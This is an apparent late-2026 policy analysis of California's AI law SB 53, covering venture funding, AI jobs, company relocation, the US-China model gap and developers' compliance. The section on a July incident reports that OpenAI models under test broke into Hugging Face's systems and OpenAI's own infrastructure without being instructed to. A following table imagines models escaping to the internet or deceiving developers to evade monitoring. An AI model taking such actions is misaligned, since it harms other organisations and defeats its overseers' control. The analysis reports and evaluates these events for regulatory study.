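California's share of American venture capital investment was already growing before SB 53. It was 46.9% in 2023, 54.2% in 2024 and 62% in 2025, according to Axios (2026), which used figures from the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association. The state's lead was larger in AI alone, where Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted $218 billion of private investment in California in 2025, about 76% of the national total. Colorado came second with $19 billion.

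California's share jumped again in 2026, to more than 75% of the total. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California's Record-Setting Investment Surge* (2026) reports that Californian companies had raised about $366 billion by 20 August, more than three times as much as the other 49 states combined.

OpenAI raised $122 billion of this in a single round, and Anthropic raised $95 billion in two. Removing both companies from each year's figures shows how the rest of the state did. In 2025 their largest rounds were $40 billion for OpenAI and $13 billion for Anthropic. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) gives a national total of $319.2 billion for that year.

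| | 2025 | 2026, to 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| California | $198 billion | $366 billion |
| Other 49 states | $121 billion | Less than $122 billion |
| California's share | 62% | More than 75% |
| California without these OpenAI and Anthropic rounds | $145 billion | $149 billion |
| California's share without them | 54% | At least 55% |

Without the two companies, California's share hardly changed. The state's other companies raised slightly more in under eight months than in all of 2025, and companies in other states had no larger increase.

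The calculation is rough. PYMNTS also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for half of California's total, or $183 billion, but their rounds add up to $217 billion, possibly because investors often pay for very large rounds in instalments. PitchBook-NVCA notes, for example, that investors had committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round earlier. If $183 billion is right, California's share without the two companies was at least 60%. For 2025, NVCA (2026) gives the state a slightly lower total of $191.2 billion, which would put its share without them at 52%. The share rose on all of these figures, by between one and eight points.

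Most companies in the "rest of California" have no duties under SB 53 because they have never trained a model above the computing threshold. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the cost of compliance, but better evidence about the fear that founders would avoid the state because of its reputation for regulation, whether or not a law applied to them. The companies that SB 53 does cover raised more money than any private companies ever had, from investors who knew about the law.

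### Counting deals instead of dollars

The number of deals is a fairer measure of where founders are, since a seed round counts as much as OpenAI's $122 billion round. California's share of deals has been much steadier. According to Axios, the state had 29.1% of American venture deals in 2023, 31.7% in 2024 and 31.5% in 2025, compared with 32.5% a decade earlier. New York was second in 2025 with 13.3%, and Texas had less than 6%.

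The 2026 figures are less favourable. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) found that the Bay Area had 22% of American deals in the first three quarters of 2025, which ended the day after Newsom signed SB 53. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 761 of the 3,653 deals that PitchBook-NVCA mapped, or 20.8%. At the earlier rate it would have had about 804, or 43 more.

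Opponents predicted this kind of decline, but there are more ordinary explanations. The 22% share was the second highest in ten years, so some fall was likely anyway. Data from a single quarter is also noisy, and PitchBook adds deals to its records as it learns of them. If the share stays near 21% for another year, the decline will deserve more attention.

One large funding round can make the dollar figures misleading. In the same quarter, the Bay Area received $98.6 billion of about $143.8 billion, or 69%. Without Anthropic's $65 billion round, the region's share would have been 43%.

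In 2024, NVCA warned Newsom that SB 1047 would drive investment to other technology hubs. Two years later, the report it publishes with PitchBook noted that the people able to build frontier AI are scarce and clustered on the West Coast, particularly in the Bay Area, and that the value created by AI may stay concentrated there if capital keeps following them. The report still criticized a "growing regulatory patchwork", but its regional analysis did not mention regulation as a reason for companies to leave.

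### AI jobs

Job postings bear more directly on the relocation claim than fundraising does, because they show where companies want to hire. California's share of American AI job postings rose from 15.7% in 2024, the figure Newsom cited, to 17.2% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. New York's share rose from 5.8% to 6.6%. The share in Texas, which opponents mentioned most often as a destination, fell from 8.8% to 8.1%.

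These figures cover the year before SB 53 took effect, so they are only a baseline for judging the law. At most, they suggest that employers did not start moving their hiring in the last three months of 2025, when they knew the law was coming. California's apparent gain over 2024 is also uncertain, because Stanford HAI warns that its supplier of job data revises past counts. One passage of the same chapter gives the state's 2025 share as 17.9%, which differs from the chapter's other figure by almost half of the apparent gain.

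California's share has fallen substantially since 2012, when it was more than 25%. AI work has spread to banks, hospitals and manufacturers across the country, mostly before California legislators had proposed any bill on frontier models. A further decline in 2026 would be as consistent with that trend as with the relocation claim.

### Where companies are based

PitchBook-NVCA has a smaller but more recent list than the state's count of 32 leading AI companies, which does not cover changes since 2024. At the end of June 2026, it listed 15 of the most valuable private venture-backed companies and classed 13 of them as AI companies. Eleven of those 13 were in California, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Databricks and Waymo, and the other two were in New York.

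The frontier developer xAI gained a parent company with ties to Texas when it merged with Elon Musk's SpaceX in the first quarter of 2026, just after SB 53 took effect. But SpaceX had announced its move to Texas in 2024, before Wiener introduced the bill. The merger also would not have freed xAI from SB 53, because the law's revenue test includes a developer's affiliates.

Texas also overtook California in 2026 as the state with the most Fortune 500 headquarters, by 57 to 56. *California loses Fortune 500 crown to Texas as billionaire tax threat looms* (Altus, 2026) reports that California had been ahead two years earlier and that major corporations had been relocating. This is evidence that Texas attracts large companies, but it is much weaker evidence about AI, because the list ranks companies in every industry by revenue, and oil companies and retailers have no duties under SB 53. A one-company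 lead can also shift without any company relocating, if a Texan company grows into the top 500 or a Californian one drops out.

Other evidence suggests that AI companies are expanding outside California while keeping their headquarters there. In November 2025, about six weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Google announced that it would invest $40 billion in Texas data centres and AI infrastructure by 2027, according to Stanford HAI's timeline. SB 53 does not regulate where a developer keeps its computers, so building in Texas does not exempt Google from the law. Cheap land and available electricity are more plausible reasons for the choice.

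Robbins (2026), in *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge*, reported in December that New York had also made gains, overtaking the Bay Area for the first time in 20 years in new funds raised by emerging venture managers. The headline suggests that these investors were escaping competition caused by AI's dominance in San Francisco, which is nearly the opposite of what the law's opponents feared.

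The evidence against SB 53 would be stronger if a developer cited the law as its reason for leaving California, as Nous Research did with SB 1047 in 2024.

### The billionaire tax

Taxes make it even harder to attribute these moves to an AI law. For most of 2026, Californians debated Proposition 40, a ballot measure that would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on most of billionaires' wealth, including their stakes in companies. Opponents said it would drive the wealthy out of the state. Voters rejected it in November (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*).

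For a founder, the wealth tax would have mattered far more than SB 53. At the $965 billion valuation that investors gave Anthropic in the second quarter, a 1% stake is worth $9.65 billion, and its owner would have owed about $480 million in tax. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and the company would pay it. A tax on personal wealth also depends on where the owner lives, so moving is a much more effective way to avoid it than to avoid SB 53.

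A billionaire who left in 2026 therefore probably had the tax in mind, even if he complained about regulation generally. Some who stayed spent heavily to defeat it. AP's *Billionaires spent big to fight California wealth tax. Voters rejected it* (2026) reports that prominent technology leaders helped fund the opposition. CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that the opposition outspent the measure's supporters by more than ten to one. Like Uber and Lyft in 2020, these leaders funded a ballot campaign amid warnings of an exodus. Because the tax was defeated, nobody will learn how many billionaires would have left if it had passed.

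Taxes could still be a reason to leave California despite the measure's defeat. The union behind the measure, SEIU-UHW, plans to try again in 2028. Voters also approved a separate tax on high incomes on the same ballot as the defeated measure, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes* (2026). That tax could affect well-paid AI researchers as well as founders. If some of them leave in 2027, people could blame either the tax or the state's AI laws, but the tax will usually be the better explanation.

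### Why rising investment does not clear the law

Investment has reached a record since SB 53, but it might have risen even faster without the law. Suppose California start-ups other than OpenAI and Anthropic would have raised $160 billion by August 2026 without SB 53, instead of $149 billion. The law would then have cost them $11 billion, or 7% of their funding. Investment would still have grown, and the state's share excluding the two companies would still have been slightly higher than in 2025, so the published totals alone cannot show whether the law reduced investment.

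The AI boom is the main reason the totals are so uninformative. AI companies received about 65% of American venture dollars in 2025 and 86% in the first half of 2026, and California dominates AI. If California's shares of AI investment and of all other investment had stayed the same, AI's growing share of venture funding would alone have raised the state's overall share from 62% to about 70%. This estimate is approximate because it combines figures from Stanford HAI and PitchBook, which define investment differently. More than half of the actual increase could therefore have happened without any company choosing California over another state.

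Capital was also becoming more expensive. Financial markets began 2026 expecting two or three interest rate cuts, but by the middle of the year they expected one or two increases over the following 12 months, according to PitchBook-NVCA. Higher rates make investors less willing to fund companies whose profits are years away. That should reduce funding everywhere, but less for AI companies, which, unlike other start-ups, have attracted capital at almost any interest rate.

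The later figures will be even harder to interpret. American venture funding fell by 40% between the second and third quarters, while the Seattle area had its best quarter in at least a decade. In *Rocket fuel*, Bishop (2026) attributes Seattle's result to large rounds for a few companies, including the rocket maker Stoke Space. But AI's share of American deal value remained high, at 82.7% for the first nine months, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026).

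AI shares then fell sharply in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's article that month, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. If investors become cautious about AI, California's share of investment will probably drop, because the state gained most from the giant funding rounds. Neither the boom nor such a drop should count as evidence for or against SB 53.

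### How large an effect would have to be

How much harm SB 53 could do unnoticed depends on how much each measure moves in an ordinary year. Between 2023 and 2025, when no frontier AI law was in force, California's share of venture dollars rose by seven or eight percentage points a year, and its share of deals moved by up to 2.6 points. The table compares those movements with four hypothetical departures.

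| Hypothetical departure | Measure | Fall in California's share | Ordinary yearly movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves to another state | Venture dollars | 19 points | 7 to 8 points |
| 100 start-ups, each raising $5 million, choose Austin | Venture dollars | 0.1 points | 7 to 8 points |
| The same 100 start-ups | Venture deals | 0.7 points | Up to 2.6 points |
| Companies advertise 1,000 AI jobs in Texas instead | AI job postings | 0.1 points | About 1.5 points |

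The funding data would clearly show the departure of a frontier laboratory, but the loss of 100 start-ups could not be distinguished from normal variation. NVCA counted 15,352 American deals in 2025, of which California had roughly 4,800. For the state's share to fall by more than it ordinarily moves, SB 53 would have to drive away about 400 of California's deals, or one in twelve. That would be a large effect for a law that places duties on very few of the companies involved.

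The relocation claim can therefore be partly tested. Encina forecast that substantial portions of the industry would close or leave under SB 1047. An exodus of that size would show clearly in these figures, and none has happened under SB 53. The think tanks' coalition made a more modest forecast, that even a marginal shift of start-ups could hurt the state's finances. That shift would be too small to see in the same figures.

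Company valuations are no better for detecting SB 53's cost, because they move too much. Suppose compliance costs Anthropic $100 million a year forever, which is probably far too high. At an interest rate of 5%, that is equivalent to a single payment of $2 billion, or 0.2% of the company's valuation. Investors had raised that valuation from $350 billion to $900 billion in three months, excluding the new money they put in.

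Comparing California with other states can reveal relocation, because a move lowers one state's share and raises another's. But if SB 53 slowed developers in every state equally, the comparison would miss the harm because each state's share would stay the same.

A better method would be to compare developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it, before and after January 2026, but there are too few frontier developers for this to work well. The most useful evidence may come from the prospectuses of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Companies must disclose the risks that matter to investors in a prospectus, so if either regards California's law as a serious cost, it will have to say so, although lawyers tend to list minor risks too.

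### The gap between American and Chinese models

Testing the prediction that a state law would make the United States lose its lead requires comparing American models with Chinese ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) and found a larger gap of six to seven months.

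Both estimates show that the leading American companies were still ahead at the end of 2026. They don't show whether that lead had grown or shrunk since SB 53 took effect, because both date from after the law and they measure different abilities. Chinese developers were already competitive before it. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store in January 2025, eight months before Newsom signed the bill.

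Even a careful series of measurements of the American lead over China would show little about SB 53's effect. The law can slow a developer down mainly by making it prepare documents before a launch. If this delayed every American release by a week and no Chinese release, a three-month lead would shrink by about 8%. Raschka's and Epoch AI's estimates of the lead differ by three months or more, so a one-week effect would be undetectable.

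Other factors affect American competitiveness in AI much more than SB 53 does. Stanford HAI found that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones. The true gap is smaller because Chinese government funds also invest in AI companies, putting in an estimated $184 billion between 2000 and 2023. Access to chips and federal decisions matter too. The Commerce Department's order in June 2026 kept Anthropic's best models off the market for longer than SB 53 plausibly could. Supporters of the law also have little basis for crediting it with the American lead, since publishing a safety framework does not make a model more capable.

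China leads in open-weight models. Raschka put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier and roughly three months behind the Chinese model Kimi. A chilling effect on open releases would matter most in this comparison. But SB 53 doesn't include the ban on releases or the liability that Li and others feared in 2024, and American companies had commercial reasons to keep their models closed long before California passed a law.

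## What AI developers have done since SB 53

A small effect of SB 53 may not show up in funding totals, but the law places heavy duties on only a few companies, and outsiders can watch what they do. OpenAI's record is the most revealing. During 2026 it published the safety framework the law requires, was accused of ignoring it, and then asked California to extend the law.

### OpenAI's framework

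OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, at least four months after SB 53 took effect. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes it as the policy document the law requires. OpenAI already had a public safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which may have served that purpose until then.

In the new document, OpenAI promises to assess every new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It will assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, with different safeguards for each tier. The European Union's code of practice uses the same four categories, so OpenAI probably wrote the document with both sets of rules in mind.

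Much of the content was not new. OpenAI told *Fortune* that the Preparedness Framework was still the "foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its existing practices fit particular regulations. The clearest addition is loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies.

### The alleged breach

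In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Its published reports on these models contained no risk tiers and no section on any of the four dangers as the new framework defines them. But OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest possible rating for cyberattacks. The company said it was "confident" it had complied.

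OpenAI may have made the assessments and kept them private, so the missing tiers do not prove that it skipped them. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A report that omits loss of control is hard to defend if OpenAI's own framework counts it among the main dangers.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies may choose their own rules but must then follow them. OpenAI could therefore have avoided the accusation by promising less. If a court found three violations and imposed the maximum fine for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million, or about 0.0025% of the $122 billion it raised in one funding round in 2026. The threat of bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

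By early December no action by the Attorney General against a developer under SB 53 had become public. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had argued that enforcement would be difficult because the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves the state dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The brief also quotes Newsom's admission that the bill he had signed "does a little, not enough". The Midas Project's complaint fits ARI's forecast, because a non-profit found the gap by reading public documents.

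The state may know more than it has published. According to the security company ObjectSecurity, officials must publish yearly summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports starting in 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers reported in the law's first year.

### Releases and costs

OpenAI's launches are evidence against the claim that developers would withhold models from Californians, and no developer is known to have done so because of SB 53. The best-documented restrictions on American models in 2026 came from the federal government.

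American companies also kept publishing open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest of them in Raschka's comparison, came out in December 2026. This is only weak evidence against the claim that SB 53 would chill open releases, because the law does not restrict them and would cover Ergo only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. It is better evidence that Amazon did not treat California's reputation for regulation as a reason to stop releasing open models.

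There seems to be no public figure for how much money or staff time SB 53 requires of a developer. OpenAI's description of its framework suggests that the main added work was documenting what it already did. The dispute over risk tiers complicates this a little, since applying a framework to every model may take more work than writing one. Still, assigning four tiers to a model that staff have already tested for months should not take much more work, unless the company has no good test for loss of control.

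### Political spending

New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws despite the funds that Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman backed in 2025, and Wiener won a seat in Congress. California's legislature also passed SB 813, on independent checks of AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill, said legislators voted "overwhelmingly" in favour, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*.

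These results are a poor measure of what the money achieved. A fund may also succeed by softening a bill or discouraging a legislator from introducing one, and New York replaced much of its stricter act with California's text. SB 813 was easy to support because it is voluntary. Technology money's clearest victory in California in 2026 was on an issue unrelated to AI safety, the defeat of the billionaire tax.

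### Why the July incident was not reportable

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their abilities fully.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, which did not happen here. The public learned about the incident because the companies chose to disclose it.

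That gap may have resulted partly from the bargaining over the bill. In September 2025, legislators narrowed the definitions of several kinds of incident to cover only those that caused actual harm. This concession looked technical at the time, but it probably made it easier for the most important AI incident of 2026 to fall outside the law.

Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake. He has a reasonable case on reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. But OpenAI could have argued that the breach raised no such risk, so it might not have had to report it even under SB 1047. Any report would have come after the breach, so only the bill's other duties, such as its safety protocol and the shutdown capability, might have prevented or limited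 it.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and protect against them throughout development. OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to request changes to the law.

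In its 2025 letter, OpenAI asked for another way to comply with California's rules, not for a veto of SB 53. Constantin's statement that OpenAI had once fought the bill therefore slightly overstates the company's opposition.

The definition matters more than the stage of development. If legislators extended the law to models in training but kept the requirement of death or injury, the law would still not cover the July incident. The table applies the current law and OpenAI's proposal to five hypothetical events, assuming none causes $1 billion in damage.

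| Event | Reportable under SB 53 now | Within OpenAI's proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| A model under test breaks into another company's systems and reads private files | No, if nobody is hurt | Yes |
| A model under test takes over part of its developer's own network | Usually not | No |
| A model under test reaches the open internet but breaks into nothing | Usually not | Probably not |
| A model under test disables another company's service without exposing any data | No, if nobody is hurt | Probably not |
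| Loss of control of a model leads to an injury | Yes | Already covered |

The second and third answers are "usually not" because SB 53 also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. OpenAI's wording would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but not the damage to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which may have been the earlier warning.

### Comparing the request with the 2024 prediction

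Two years earlier, OpenAI had told Wiener that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The company would probably not have asked for a wider version of SB 53 if it had expected the same effect.

OpenAI asked for duties that apply during development, even though rules on work inside a laboratory are the ones a company could most plausibly escape by moving. This suggests that it either thought the duties would cost little to meet or expected other states and Congress to adopt them too.

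However, the request does not refute the 2024 prediction, because SB 1047 went much further and OpenAI could support monitoring without accepting the rest of that bill. OpenAI's position in August 2026 is good evidence about how burdensome reporting rules are, but weak evidence about how burdensome SB 1047 would have been.

### Why OpenAI changed its position

New evidence best explains the timing of the request, which came within weeks of the incident and dealt with the same kind of conduct. OpenAI wrote in its policy paper that its investigations showed why the whole industry needed stronger safety and cybersecurity standards. Critics of SB 1047 could describe loss of control as speculative in 2024, but by August 2026 OpenAI had an example from its own laboratory.

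Reputation probably mattered too. OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public, and customers and investors had just learned that its models had attacked another company. Asking for regulation is an easy way to look responsible, and an industry-wide standard makes the failure look less specific to OpenAI. The Midas Project's complaint strengthens this suspicion, because OpenAI was asking for new duties on dangerous models in development while its published reports omitted the loss-of-control tiers that its existing framework promised. But concern for its reputation does not explain why OpenAI proposed specific statutory language, since a general call for better rules would have looked just as good.

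The details of the request are consistent with OpenAI wanting to shape the rules. California was likely to respond to the incident whatever OpenAI did, and the company that proposes the first definition has a good chance of influencing the final one. OpenAI's definition was narrow, and four weeks later Newsom asked officials for a broader one that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting protocols, with the United States in the lead. OpenAI had wanted a single set of rules since 2025, and a Californian amendment that it had helped write could become part of a national standard.

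OpenAI may have had all of these motives. The policy paper also supports independent assessments and government evaluations before release, which go well beyond the minimum a company would offer just to repair its image. The incident most likely convinced OpenAI that stricter rules were coming, and perhaps that they were needed. Self-interest influenced which rules it proposed. A better test of its sincerity would be whether it supports a reporting duty that also covers failures inside its own network.

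### What implementation has shown

The most detailed study of SB 53 in practice is the Carnegie Endowment's report of 10 November 2026. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": legislators can act early and risk entrenching rules that do not work, or wait and leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by requiring developers to produce evidence that later laws can use.

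By that standard, the first year was mixed. Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had no legally binding promise to compare with OpenAI's reports. But the public learned of the July incident, the most important evidence of the year, through channels other than the law. Ziosi and colleagues therefore want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to build up the organisations that can evaluate models.

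They also treat basic questions as unsettled, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The answers will affect compliance costs. A developer that found it cheap to comply with SB 53 in 2026 may find it more expensive once the state decides how much detail it expects, so a year without visible harm to the industry is weak evidence of how the law will affect it in its final form.

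Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject. Cuéllar, who also helped lead Newsom's 2025 expert group, has gone to Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, now works at OpenAI, and another contributor works at the state office that receives incident reports. They know the field well, but they are not entirely independent of the companies or the state.

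### California's audit laws

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that prepare for outside checks but don't require them. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets the state recognise independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety risks. According to Senator Jerry McNerney, these organisations will have to show expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess.

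Developers can decide whether to get an assessment. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that if somebody sues a developer over harm from its AI, an assessment will be relevant to the company's liability but will not settle it. That gives a careful developer a modest legal reason to pay for one. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register with the state and meet standards of independence and reporting, starting in 2029, but it does not require developers to hire an auditor.

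These laws should cost developers almost nothing unless the state later requires audits, and that possibility matters more to a competitiveness argument than the laws themselves.

Newsom moved towards compulsory audits on 18 September. In his executive order, the Governor of California gave officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 for the preparatory work on auditors. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on four changes to the law:

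- placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- widening the definition of incidents that companies must report

Newsom asked whether these changes were technically feasible and likely to work, but did not ask what they would cost or whether companies might leave. In the order's preamble, he declared that California's laws had proved innovation and growth "fully compatible" with regulation. The evidence for this was weak, because SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months and his count of leading AI companies was two years old.

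### The November recommendations

The recommendations of 18 November went beyond the order's four questions and proposed minimum standards set by the state. According to the Governor of California, companies would also need verified plans for containing dangerous models. Saxena (2026) reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the proposed emergency power would let California order a shutdown when a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it.

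California would not immediately use the proposed power to cap AI systems that build their own successors. *Newsom*, an AI Special Session campaign page that demands an immediate cap, quotes the recommendation against one. Such a cap would limit research directly, so it is the proposal most likely to revive the argument about protecting the national lead in AI. A developer that could not automate its research in San Francisco would have a real reason to automate it in another state, or to warn that a Chinese company would do it first.

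Another recommendation would undo part of SB 53's protection for young companies by classifying a company as a large developer if it spends heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI, welcomed the proposal. A hypothetical laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and earns $50 million has only the lighter duties under SB 53, but could have the heaviest ones under the new test. The change would address the trade groups' 2025 complaint about the revenue test.

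Nobody can yet estimate what these proposals would cost. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, quoted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), noted that the recommendations leave the legislature to decide who chooses the verifiers and who pays for them. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory all year would presumably cost more than the annual audit that SB 1047 required.

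### Competitiveness claims in the new debate

Andrew Freedman, whose X account bears Fathom's name, expected disagreements over "logistics, timing, and costs" and over the powers of the states. The governor's office selected his comment and the other reactions from supporters, so they are weak evidence of how strongly companies objected. Moses expects AI laboratories to resist any law that lets the government shut down their models, and expects federal lawyers to challenge binding safety requirements.

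The argument about China came from President Trump. Kuang reported in September that Trump wanted to speed up AI development because of Chinese competition and had dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". Several industry leaders, by contrast, had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development.

The companies had not necessarily abandoned the national-lead claim. On 14 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for federal regulation and for government help in negotiating a slowdown treaty with China. An executive could consistently support such a treaty and oppose a California cap on competitive grounds, because the treaty would bind both countries while the cap would bind only developers within the state's reach. But someone who publicly calls for the whole industry to slow down will find it harder to object to a state law merely because it causes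 delay.

Newsom said on 23 November that his staff had drafted legislation and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported that he wanted legislative leaders to agree before he called lawmakers back. Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026) reported that by early December he was planning an executive order to help agencies prepare for the new rules before the legislature had passed them.

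His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised that from January he will pursue standards, independent verification, fuller incident reporting and shutdown authority. A bill he signs in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless it passes as an urgent law, which requires a two-thirds vote.
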